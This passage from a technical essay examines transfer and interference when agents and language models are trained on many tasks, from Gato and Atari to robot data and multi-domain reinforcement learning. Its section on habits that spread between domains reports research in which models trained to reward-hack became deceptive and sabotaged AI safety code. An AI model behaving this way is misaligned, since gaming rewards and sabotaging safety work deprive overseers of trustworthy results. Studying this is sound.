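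"A Generalist Agent" also examines Gato's internal activity on 11 tasks, halfway through the network. Each task formed its own cluster, and tasks from the same domain were close together. Separate skills would produce these clusters, but a shared procedure applied to very different inputs might too.

### Four tasks that Gato had not seen

Reed and colleagues tested transfer by removing all data for four tasks before pretraining. They used the 364-million-weight version to save computation and fine-tuned it on limited numbers of demonstrations of each task. The table shows the two most important comparisons.

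| New task | All data, compared with the task's own domain | Text and images only, compared with no pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart (simulated control) | Better | No benefit |
| Assembly with a robot arm (Meta-World) | Slightly better | Worse |
| Collecting apples (DeepMind Lab) | No difference | Better |
| Boxing (Atari) | No benefit from either | No benefit |

The cartpole and assembly results are evidence that other domains can help. In both tasks the agent receives numbers rather than images, and pretraining on all the data gave the best results. But variety alone was not enough, since pretraining on only text and images did not help on cartpole and was worse than starting from random weights on assembly.

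In DeepMind Lab, pretraining on other tasks from the same domain already brought the agent close to the maximum reward of 19. More data could hardly have raised the score, so this result doesn't show that data from other domains was useless. Text and images helped here when the network had no control data, perhaps because the simulated scenes look fairly natural.

On Boxing, the network with random weights seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones.

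A robot experiment gave a much more favourable result. Gato's robot data showed an arm stacking a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations of a new goal, stacking blue on green, and fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated examples. Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts on the real robot. A network trained from scratch on the new goal usually moved towards the blue block but completed a stable stack only once in 200 attempts (0.5%).

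Gato's benefit from pretraining is large, but most of it could come from data in the robot's own domain. The pretraining data included 387,000 successful stacks in simulation and about 15,000 on the real arm, so Gato could already grasp and place blocks. The experiment didn't include a version pretrained only on stacking, so it can't show whether the Atari or text data helped.

All these gains required further training. An agent with a general procedure for pursuing goals might be able to take on a new task as soon as it sees what the task is. In early tests, showing Gato a demonstration of a new task did not significantly affect its performance. But Gato can attend to only 1,024 tokens at a time, which may cover just a few moments of a task with images, so it may have seen too little of the demonstration to learn from.

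### Why pretraining did not help with Boxing

Reed and colleagues suggest that Boxing gained nothing from pretraining because its images look so different from the rest of the data. But pretraining on Atari alone, without photographs or robot simulations, didn't help either, so their explanation requires Boxing to look too different even from other Atari games.

Other studies show that visual differences between Atari games don't usually prevent transfer. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), a transformer pretrained on 41 games and fine-tuned on a little data from five others beat an agent trained from scratch on each new game. The comparison is loose because the agent trained from scratch used a different learning algorithm. The pretrained transformer still did worse than single-game agents on the games it had trained on, so pretraining on many games can help with new ones even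 when it doesn't produce the best agent for the original games.

*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* includes a better-matched test, in which an agent pretrained on 40 games scored 45% higher on five new games than an identical network trained from scratch. Only the image-processing layers carried over, so features learnt from some Atari games were useful in others. The new games included Pong and Space Invaders, which don't look much like each other.

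That benefit depended on having recordings of the new game. When the agent had to collect its own data in Space Invaders, none of the pretrained networks worked well. The paper suggests that they had not learnt how to explore, which better visual features wouldn't fix.

The benefit of earlier training can vary widely even between games that look alike. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) studied 72 built-in variants of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, with changes such as moving shields or a narrower paddle. Agents that had learnt the basic game and then practised a variant for 10 million steps usually benefited from the earlier training, but the size of the benefit varied a great deal. A policy's success on a variant before any practice depended heavily on how the changes combined.

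What a network learns to predict may matter more for transfer to new games than how the games look. In *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) pretrained the same image network on 50 Atari games in many different ways. They then froze it and trained new output layers on ten new games of familiar types and five with unfamiliar rules, such as matching colours. Learning about objects and movement from images or video helped on both sets. Learning to predict actions helped further on the familiar types, despite their new visuals, but added little where the rules were unfamiliar. Learning to predict rewards gave the best results on the original 50 games but carried over less well to new ones.

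Gato learnt to predict actions but not images, and mostly from successful play. Kim and colleagues found that training on recordings of skilled play improved results on the original games but transferred less well than training on a mixture of good and bad play, perhaps because skilled play is repetitive. Predicting only actions and relying on successful play could both have limited what Gato learnt from Atari, although nobody has tested whether changing them would help with Boxing.

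Venuto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets*, found transfer even between games with no actions in common. Their agent had plenty of video of a target game, but only 12 minutes of it were labelled with the player's actions. A second network, the *inverse dynamics model*, learnt to infer each missing action from the images before and after it. Pretraining on four other games raised scores on the target game by up to about five times. Pretraining on Freeway alone, where the player moves up and down, helped in Breakout, where the player moves left and right.

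Pretraining the policy without the inverse dynamics model did not produce these gains. The useful shared knowledge was apparently how actions change the screen, and it helped because most action labels were missing. Gato had all its action labels, so training on the same games might have helped it less.

Unusual visuals may still have made Boxing harder, but they are at best a partial explanation. Boxing is only one game, so the result is weak evidence about transfer between Atari games in general.

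### When other domains help

Work since 2025 on robots and commercial games suggests that training on other domains helps most when data on the new task are scarce and those domains share something the task needs. Most of these studies use imitation learning, as Gato did.

Training on data from other robots tends to help more when the target robot has little data of its own. *Physical AI* (2026) recounts that RT-1-X, a model trained on data from many types of robot, beat the original methods in four of five settings with little data. Where the target robot had plenty of data, RT-1-X did not beat a model trained on that robot. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports the same tendency. Models trained on one robot did badly at tasks recorded only on another, and joint training with a method that aligns the robots' movements did much better. For the robot with the most data, simply adding recordings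 from other robots helped less.

Human recordings can also help a robot. In *EWAM* (2026), pretraining on them raised a two-armed robot's success rate on 50 simulated tasks from 36.2% to 66.9% with the same amount of training on robot data. *EgoX* (2026) combined human recordings with data from several robots and raised average progress from 0.63 to 0.80, where 1 means completing the task. The gain from the full mixture was about twice as large in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones. But the mixture also included data from the target robot doing other tasks, so the contribution from humans and other robots was smaller than the total gain.

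Pretraining on more kinds of robot doesn't always give a model a better starting point for a new task. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a model pretrained on data from one robot with the same model pretrained on data from 22. The 22 included the robots used in the tests, which should have helped. On a real robot with 100 demonstrations per task, the single-robot version averaged 0.43 and the multi-robot version 0.38. In simulation, the multi-robot version was slightly ahead with 125 demonstrations per task, level with 250 and behind with more.

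The single-robot recordings were also more consistent in quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of robots. Shi and colleagues claim only that good data from one robot can be enough.

Training on a variety of tasks helped in one set of experiments, which compared three equally large samples of one robot's data by fine-tuning on the same four new tasks. The sample spread over all tasks averaged a score of 0.46, compared with 0.36 for the sample of tasks most relevant to the test and 0.33 for the sample from a small number of settings. The varied sample contained fewer examples of the skills the test required (59% against 71%), so its advantage can't come from extra practice at those skills.

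In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) show more directly which skills carry over. They trained a model to imitate players in 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, using one gamepad format for all of them. They left one game at a time out of pretraining, then compared fine-tuning on that game with training from scratch on the same amount of data and computation. Pretraining improved task completion by 10% on average in a game with an unusual overhead view and by 25% in a 3D action game. With 30 hours of data from the action game, the improvement was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks that depended on the game's own mechanics.

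The last comparison looks like the transfer of reusable skills, since a general method for working out how to reach a goal should have helped with unfamiliar mechanics too. However, the model reacts to a single image and can't plan far ahead, so it had little chance to learn such a method.

The common gamepad may have made transfer easier than it was for Gato. *Game-TARS* (2025) criticises Gato for encoding actions differently in different domains, which could hide similarities between them. No one has retrained Gato with a common format to measure the effect.

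### Transfer and interference in the same robots

*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (Abe, Osa and colleagues, 2026) tested both joint training and transfer to a new robot, using agents that learn from recorded rewards. The data came from 16 simulated walking robots, including nine with four legs and six with two. The network receives a description of each robot's body, so it can tell the robots apart.

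For the transfer test, a policy was pretrained on 15 robots and fine-tuned on the one left out. Learning was markedly faster than from scratch on all three robots shown: the four-legged Badger and the two-legged Cassie and Unitree G1.

The effect of joint training depended on the quality of the recordings. With expert recordings, the joint agent averaged 63.4 and separate agents averaged 63.3. With recordings in which 70% of the steps came from early, unskilled stages of training, the joint agent averaged 37.6 and separate agents averaged 39.4, but the scores for some robots changed greatly.

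| Robot | Legs | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | 4 | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Badger | 4 | 16.0 | 40.5 |
| ANYmal B | 4 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| Unitree H1 | 2 | 54.5 | 6.0 |
| Unitree G1 | 2 | 78.9 | 0.9 |

The Unitree G1 robot learnt faster after pretraining on the other robots, but almost completely failed when it shared a network with them and the training data was poor. What a network learns from other robots can therefore help with a new one, even when training on all of them at once is harmful. Fine-tuning avoids this harm because the network no longer has to control the other robots.

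Abe and colleagues attribute the failures to gradient conflict. They report a correlation of 0.815 between how much a robot gained from joint training and how similar its gradients were, on average, to those of the other robots. Earlier reinforcement learning studies lacked this kind of task-by-task comparison, but the reported correlation covers only the six robots whose scores changed by more than 10 points. Across all 16 robots, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.28. ANYmal B had the lowest average similarity of any robot, yet joint training barely lowered its score.

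Their remedy works better than this correlation suggests. They group robots with similar bodies and update the policy on one group at a time, which raised the average on the poor data from 37.6 to 52.0. Random groups reached only 38.7, so it matters which robots share an update. Grouping also increases the number of updates. An ordinary agent with as many updates, each on a smaller batch, reached 44.2, so the extra updates could account for nearly half of the gain.

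### Transfer by working out the rules

*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) reports a more abstract kind of transfer than sharing similar bodies or common game skills. Its agent, built on a language model, works out a game's rules by reasoning about what happens when it acts, then uses those rules to plan. After training only on Minesweeper, the agent could play FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. Training on FrozenLake also carried over to Minesweeper. Since the two games have different rules, the paper concludes that the agent transferred its ability to learn a game by reasoning.

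This is closer to unified competence than anything in Gato's results, because the agent applies one method to different goals. But both games are small grid puzzles, and the language model had learnt from a vast range of text before it played either, so some of its ability to reason about rules presumably came from that text rather than from training on reward.

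## Interference in language models trained by reinforcement learning

IMPALA began with random weights, whereas a language model has already learnt to predict a vast range of text before reinforcement learning starts. Developers have usually also given it *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains it to reproduce worked answers. It can therefore already solve some problems in most domains. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in Zhu and colleagues' first experiment scored 83% on a mathematics test and 15% on a programming test before reinforcement learning. Such a model has less difficulty finding a first reward, a problem that held back many Atari and DMLab-30 agents. Every domain also uses the same actions, because every answer is a sequence of tokens, and the prompt normally makes the task clear.

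Training a pretrained model on one domain can also damage skills it already had in others, which researchers call *forgetting*. A full test therefore compares the trained model with the original model as well as with experts. A jointly trained model could improve on the original in every domain and still fall short of every expert.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

Zhu and colleagues trained their model on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and programming, either mixed together or one after another. They did this once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO, which judges each answer against the model's other answers to the same prompt. In the first experiment they used *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction to it:

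$$W' = W + BA.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. If $W$ is 2,048 by 2,048 and $A$ and $B$ have a width of 32, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 34.9% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| Fine-tuning, mixed | 84.6% | 38.9% | 34.0% | 16.0% |
| Fine-tuning, in stages | 78.2% | 31.1% | 9.0% | 14.3% |
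| Reinforcement learning, mixed | 85.2% | 43.2% | 37.0% | 15.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, in stages | 86.6% | 49.3% | 43.0% | 17.3% |

Training in stages lowered accuracy by 23.1% with fine-tuning and raised it by 24.9% with reinforcement learning, averaging the proportional changes on four tests. The logic test accounts for about three quarters of the fine-tuning loss. On the other three tests, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by an average of 7%.

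Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differed in a similar way when training used a single domain. Fine-tuning on science cut the logic score from 31% to 10%, while reinforcement learning on science left it at 31%. On average, fine-tuning on one domain lowered accuracy in the others by 5.1 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 2.3 points.

Reinforcement learning also changed the weights much less than fine-tuning did. The total change had a length of about 0.03, compared with 7.4 for fine-tuning. With reinforcement learning, the changes for different domains were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of about 0.00001. With fine-tuning, the cosine similarity was at least 0.1 in absolute value and was negative for some pairs of domains.

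### Why the updates overlap so little

Zhu and colleagues offer two reasons, and the first comes from the way GRPO computes advantages. Suppose the model writes $G$ answers to a prompt. Let $S_k$ be the direction in weight space that makes answer $k$ more likely, $\bar S$ the average of these directions, and $\hat A_k$ the answer's advantage. Because the advantages of the $G$ answers sum to zero, subtracting $\bar S$ from every direction leaves the update unchanged:

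$$\mathbf{g} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \hat A_k\, S_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \hat A_k\,(S_k - \bar S).$$

The component shared by a prompt's answers therefore cancels out of the update. Suppose a mathematics prompt has two answers, with directions $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(10, -1, 0)$. If only the first is correct, the advantages are +1 and −1 and the update is $(0, 1, 0)$. If a programming prompt has answers with directions $(-10, 0, 1)$ and $(-10, 0, -1)$, and again only the first is correct, the update is $(0, 0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to the mathematics update. Fine-tuning on the two correct answers would follow $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(-10, 0, 1)$, which point in nearly opposite directions.

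The second reason is that the answers come from the model's own policy. A model's answers to the same prompt differ relatively little, so $S_k - \bar S$ stays small. Fine-tuning, by contrast, has to pull the model towards text it might never have written.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the dot product of two tasks' gradients can't exceed a limit, and that for reinforcement learning this limit depends only on the differences between answers. The theorem doesn't explain why the gradients should be perpendicular, because two short gradients that point in opposite directions also satisfy the limit. The measure also treats a large positive dot product as interference, although a positive dot product means that the tasks agree.

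A similarity of 0.00001 isn't surprising, because random directions in a network this large have a typical cosine of about 0.00003. Overlap is even less likely because only about a fifth of the weights changed by more than 0.00001 under reinforcement learning. The measurement shows that the weight changes for the different domains had no noticeable direction in common, but the changes could still interfere with each other's effects.

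Another of the team's experiments suggests that they don't. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the model, or expert, on each domain, then added all the experts' weight changes to the original model. They report that the combined model kept about 95% of the experts' performance, but the original model already had most of that performance. The experts improved on the original model by 9.3 points and the combined model by 6.6. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 6.5 and 3.3, so adding the changes lost about half the benefit. A short round of further training, on 5% as much data, more than made up the loss at both sizes.

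This experiment trained all the weights, so the contrast between the two methods doesn't depend on LoRA. Staged fine-tuning again did badly at both sizes, and staged reinforcement learning did slightly better than the experts on average. Mixed reinforcement learning scored below the experts by 0.4 points in the smaller model and 0.9 in the larger one, which is very slight negative transfer. Both models belong to the same family, and all four domains have answers that a program can check.

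Other researchers agree that models trained by reinforcement learning forget less, but they disagree about why. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes this to training on the model's own answers and finds that the advantage estimate matters much less, which counts against the first half of Zhu and colleagues' explanation. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting depends on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task move from the original ones, regardless of the training method. In robot control, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that the model's own data were not enough, since agents that learnt tasks in sequence kept their old skills only when training combined a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning on fresh experience and LoRA.

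### Damage without conflicting gradients

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found little interference between domains in the Guru study, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six domains, separately and mixed. The mixed model did about as well as each single-domain model and sometimes better. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training came from other domains, but performance on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do and reading tables improved much less without training on those tasks. They suggest that the first three domains are common in pretraining text, so almost any reinforcement learning can bring those skills out.

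The exception was training only on mathematics with the easier problems removed. Compared with training on the full set, this raised accuracy on a hard mathematics competition from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered accuracy on a test of simple programming from 82.3% to 73.1%. The simple programming score fell sharply after about 100 training steps. Accuracy on a harder programming test barely changed, so the damage was to simple programming, which the model already did well.

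Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found a larger drop in performance when training in stages. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The mathematics score rose to 66.5 after the mathematics stage, fell to 59.9 after question answering and ended at 57.7, lower than before the mathematics stage. The programming score fell by only about 2 points over the same period. Mixed training also left the mathematics score below that of the mathematics expert.

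These results don't fit the claim that tasks coexist under reinforcement learning, yet the gradients looked much as that claim would predict. During mixed training, the cosine between mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero. Ding and colleagues explain the damage by the curvature of the loss. If later training moves the weights by $\boldsymbol\delta$, the loss on the earlier domain changes by

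$$\Delta L = \mathbf{g}\cdot\boldsymbol\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\boldsymbol\delta^\top \bar H\, \boldsymbol\delta,$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ is the earlier domain's gradient and $\bar H$ its average curvature along the way. At the end of the mathematics stage $\mathbf{g}$ is near zero, so the first term is small whatever the later training does. Suppose the mathematics loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + 50y^2$ and training has reached $x = y = 0$. Moving $x$ by 0.2 raises the loss by 0.02, while moving $y$ by 0.2 raises it by 2. A gradient comparison at the starting point can't tell these two moves apart.

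Ding and colleagues measured the curvature along the direction they suspected and found it 4 to 7 times as high as along comparable random directions. To find where the damage might occur, they also compared the tenth of neurons that changed most in each expert, and found little overlap between domains. But many of the neurons most active in mathematics were also among the most active in question answering. Training on one domain can therefore alter neurons that another domain relies on, even if the other domain's own training barely changed them.

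Two repairs support this account and indicate that later training disrupted the model's mathematical skill without erasing it. Undoing the later changes in a selected 9.8% of the model recovered 57% of the mathematics performance lost to question-answering training, with little effect on question answering. Briefly resuming mathematics training raised the final model's score from 57.7 back to 66.0.

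The disagreement with Zhu and colleagues remains unexplained. The lack of checkable answers in creative writing cannot account for most of the loss in mathematics, because three quarters of that loss came before the creative writing stage. The two groups used different models, data and orders of training, any of which could matter.

A similar problem can arise within mixed training. *One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study, found that domain gradients agreed in 9 of 16 runs, but some of those runs still suffered substantial damage. The study also counted how often one update made a token less likely and the next made it more likely again. This backtracking had a correlation of 0.40 with later damage, while gradient similarity predicted damage poorly. With only 16 runs, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.69. The study's predictions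 of which tokens would rebound were also only slightly better than chance.

Averages over a whole model can hide conflict between tasks in some of its parts. Ding and colleagues found that the gradients for mathematics and question answering consistently conflicted in some layers and agreed in others. Cai and colleagues found similar variation between chat and mathematics, so their method corrects gradients one module at a time.

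Test averages can also hide interference. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained on mathematics with one trained on several domains, using 64 attempts at each of 30 competition problems. The multi-domain model had a higher average, but it did worse on 11 problems, better on 16 and the same on 3. Some of the differences on individual problems may be due to chance.

### Conflict between phases of one task

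Interference might also occur within a single task if its stages require different behaviour. An agent that has to heat some food and put it away must first search, then use an appliance, then carry the food somewhere. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that one set of weights receives conflicting signals from such phases. Their method adds four LoRA modules to a frozen language model and trains a router to choose one at each step. A penalty discourages frequent switching, so the same module normally handles a run of consecutive steps. This reduced the number of switches per attempt from 45 to about 8.

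The method outperformed the same training algorithm without modules by 7.7% on text-based household tasks and by 14.9% on simulated online shopping. A version with 1.5 billion parameters outperformed a 7-billion-parameter baseline.

These gains are consistent with conflict between phases, but they are indirect evidence for it. The paper defines a phase as a stretch during which the router keeps the same module, so the phases need not match any division a person would recognise. In its clearest measurement, which compares different kinds of task, simple pick-and-place tasks supplied more than half of the loss in 75% of training batches, while the more complex tasks did so in 5%. The paper describes this as simple tasks occupying 75% of the parameters, but the measurement covers only their share of the loss. This imbalance could reflect frequent tasks dominating rare ones, without any conflict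 between phases.

### How laboratories train on many domains

Developers who want one model for mathematics, programming, conversation and computer use can mix the domains in each batch, train on them in sequence, or train separate experts and distil them into one model. Recent technical reports describe all three methods, often combined in training a single model.

*GLM-5* (2026) describes training a model on a mix of mathematics, science, programming and problems that require tools, in roughly equal shares. The model made steady and significant gains in all four domains. The developers then trained it for agent tasks and for general conversation in separate stages. They found that training in sequence can cause "cumulative degradation of previously acquired capabilities", and added a final stage of distillation from earlier versions of the model to restore those capabilities.

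In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA ordered the training stages to limit interference. They found that training on strict instructions, such as keeping an answer under 200 words, can make answers less appealing to people. Later training on human preferences hardly affected instruction following, so they put instruction training first. They combined science questions, tool use and structured output in one stage because they saw no loss on any benchmark, and kept long documents in a separate stage because adding other domains to it hurt unrelated skills.

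The order of the training stages did not prevent all the damage. Some stages shortened the model's reasoning, which could lower its mathematics scores. To repair this, the team distilled from three earlier versions of the model, using the version from before any reinforcement learning as the mathematics teacher. Their previous model had rarely lost abilities under this kind of sequence, and they attribute the new difficulty to the larger number of training environments.

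DeepSeek went further and dropped mixed reinforcement learning. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) largely follows the one for DeepSeek-V3.2, but replaces the mixed stage with distillation from more than ten experts. The stated aim is to avoid the "performance degradation often encountered in traditional weight-merging or mixed RL techniques". Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) cites a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses the same term for the effect of averaging experts' weights and of fine-tuning on several domains in sequence, so it isn't evidence against mixed reinforcement learning.

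The number of experts varies widely. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, including separate ones for safety and for declining to answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

In these pipelines the student writes its own answers, much as the student in Actor-Mimic chose its own actions. The expert for that domain then rates every token. In one common version, the advantage of token $y_t$, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, is

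$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_{\text{expert}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the expert gives it 60%, the advantage is about +1.1 and training makes the token more likely. If the expert gives it 5%, the advantage is about −1.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score to a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long.

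In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the methods, starting each from the same 30-billion-parameter model. They trained on mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, and measured how much of each expert's improvement the combined model achieved. In software engineering, for example, the starting model solved 35.8% of problems, the expert 51.2% and the mixed model 48.8%, so the mixed model achieved 84% of the expert's improvement. The table gives the average over the three domains.

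| Method | Share of the experts' improvement |
|---|---|
| Distillation on the student's own answers | 94% |
| Mixed batches | 88% |
| Adding up the experts' weight changes | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the experts' answers | 82% |
| Domains in sequence | 78% |
| Averaging the experts' weights | 33% |

Mixed training therefore lost about an eighth of the improvement, which is much milder than the damage to IMPALA on Atari. Training in sequence did worse, mainly because the model kept only 57% of the improvement in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite, with training in stages beating mixed training, so neither ranking seems to hold generally.

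Distillation's lead over mixed training is also modest. Mixed training scored higher on one of the two mathematics tests and one of the two instruction tests. Most of the team works at Xiaomi, which uses the distillation method in its own models, so an independent replication would be useful. Distillation needed far fewer samples to reach the experts' level, not counting those used to train the experts.

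Distillation can also lose skills. MiMo-V2-Flash matched or beat its best teacher on most tests, but scored lower on a web-search benchmark (45.4 against 51.7) and on creative writing (86.2 against 90.1). The creative-writing teacher was the student itself before distillation, so learning from the other teachers had made it worse at creative writing. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) also reports that students can fail to recover some of their teachers' abilities. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA guards against such losses in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher wherever no specialist is available.

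The spread of this method is weak evidence about how severe interference is, because there are other reasons to use it. Different teams can train experts at the same time with different settings, and a failed run affects only one expert. Grouping similar tasks also saves computing time, since short answers don't have to wait for long ones. Separate training on one kind of task can also improve others, as in MiMo-V2-Flash, where reinforcement learning on programming tasks alone improved mathematics, general reasoning and other agent tasks.

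### Habits that spread between domains

Most of these tests measure whether a model can do a task. Training in one domain can also change how a model behaves in others, for instance whether it deceives its users.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did so, and neither did models fine-tuned on secure code or on examples in which the user requested the same insecure code for a security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change, which seems to depend on what the examples imply about the writer's intentions.

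Turner, Soligo and colleagues found the same effect later that year when they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Some models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters. A rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to produce it, so a very small change to the weights can alter behaviour across many subjects.

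Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which Zhu and colleagues would expect to disturb other domains. But Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) reported a similar spread from reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks where such cheating worked. As the model learnt to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive and to cooperate with malicious requests. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

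When the researchers changed the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable, the model still learnt to cheat, but most of its misconduct elsewhere disappeared. The same behaviour was rewarded in both cases, so its influence on the model's conduct elsewhere must have depended on how the model interpreted it. The documents about cheating may have made the misconduct spread more easily than it would in ordinary training.

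## Does interference show that an agent is a set of separate skills?

When training on one task damages another, it is natural to suspect that the network has learnt a separate behaviour for each task and that these behaviours get in each other's way. From there it is a short step to a conclusion about goals:

1. Tasks interfere when one network learns them together.
2. They interfere because they compete for limited capacity.
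3. Competition for capacity pushes training towards behaviours that are specific to each task.
4. An agent made of task-specific behaviours has no general way of pursuing goals.

If all four premises are true, varied training does not by default produce an agent with unified competence.

Drexler comes close to this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He disputes the common assumption that very capable AI will be a single agent with its own goals. He cites Teh and colleagues' work on Distral as evidence that transfer is hard even between similar games, and questions why anyone would then expect a compelling advantage from training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks. This is mainly a point about what developers should build, but Drexler also expects a single network that learns such tasks to reproduce their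 divisions internally, where they are harder to see.

### Whether tasks interfere

Joint training can harm individual tasks, but IMPALA gained from it on DMLab-30 and lost heavily on Atari, so training on varied tasks doesn't always cause a net loss. A defender of the argument can reply that tasks may interfere even when joint training helps them overall, which makes the premise plausible for most joint training.

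Interference requires shared weights. If a maze skill and a laser-tag skill used separate weights, an update to the maze weights would not affect the laser-tag skill. Harmful interference is therefore evidence against completely separate skills. It is still compatible with skills that share a wall detector, or that happen to use some of the same weights but have nothing useful in common.

Interference is also compatible with a single planner. Suppose an agent uses one planning procedure for thirty tasks, and one of them is a fast shooting game that rewards quick reactions. Updates from that game might make the planner plan fewer steps ahead, which would harm every task that needs a long plan. An agent with a single planner could therefore have more widespread interference than an agent with separate skills.

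### Whether they interfere for lack of room

Larger networks often reduce negative transfer, as one would expect if the tasks had lacked network capacity. But in some cases the main obstacle was training. PopArt nearly doubled IMPALA's median score on Atari by rescaling its updates, and distillation fitted several games' policies into networks the same size as ones where joint training on reward had failed.

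The premise could be weakened to cover these cases by saying that tasks might compete for influence over each update, even when the network has enough capacity for all of them. That reasonably describes what happened on Atari, but it gives less support to the next step of the argument. Unequal rewards only affect which solution training reaches, whereas a shortage of capacity limits which solutions the network can represent at all. If Crazy Climber's larger returns dominate the updates, the agent will play Bowling badly whether it is learning separate skills or a common planner.

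### Whether a shortage of room favours separate skills

If a network uses different weights for two conflicting tasks, neither task's updates can damage the other, so both should improve faster. Training might then reinforce the separation. In a machine translation system that Drexler describes, a managing component sends each sentence fragment to a few small networks chosen from thousands, and the small networks came to specialise in particular aspects of grammar and meaning during training. But the designers had already divided the system into small networks, so the example shows that training can assign roles to existing parts, not that it would have created the parts.

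Phases of a single task, such as searching for food and then heating it, may also conflict, so the split need not follow the boundaries between tasks. If this conflict led the agent to learn the phases as separate skills, those skills could be useful in many other tasks.

Limited capacity can favour sharing. Suppose each separate skill needs 1 unit of capacity, and a common planner needs 10 units plus 0.5 for each task. For $n$ tasks, the planner needs $10 + 0.5n$ units, which is less than the $n$ units for separate skills when there are more than 20 tasks. In a network with 27 units, thirty separate skills would not fit, but a planner for thirty tasks would, because it needs only 25. With ten tasks and 12 units, only the separate skills would fit, because they need 10 units and the planner needs 15.

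More generally, if a separate skill costs $s$, the planner's fixed cost is $F$ and its cost per task is $c$, the planner is cheaper when

$$n > \frac{F}{s - c}, \qquad \text{provided that } c < s.$$

A planner has to store each task's goal and the effects of its actions in that task. If the storage per task rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the planner must cover more than 100 tasks before it uses less storage than separate skills, and at 1 it never does. All the DMLab-30 tasks have the same physics, so a planner could learn most of the effects of its actions once. Atari games each have their own rules, which could make the storage per task much higher. Adding very different tasks therefore lets more tasks share the planner, but it also increases the storage each one needs.

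Tasks can also share components that take fewer units than a planner. Suppose a shared perception system takes 3 units, and each task then needs a policy that takes 0.7 units.

| Tasks | Separate skills | Shared perception, separate policies | Common planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 24 | 25 |
| 40 | 40 | 31 | 30 |

Under these assumptions, sharing only perception takes the fewest resources when there are between 10 and 35 tasks. Limited resources favour sharing something, but not necessarily a procedure for pursuing goals. This fits the studies of trained networks, which found many reused parts and little evidence of a search that works across different kinds of goals.

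### Why varied training might produce a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons to expect varied training to produce something like the common planner. It defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A trained network that does this is a *mesa-optimiser*. Unified competence also requires the same search to serve different goals. A network that could only search for good chess moves would be a mesa-optimiser without unified competence.

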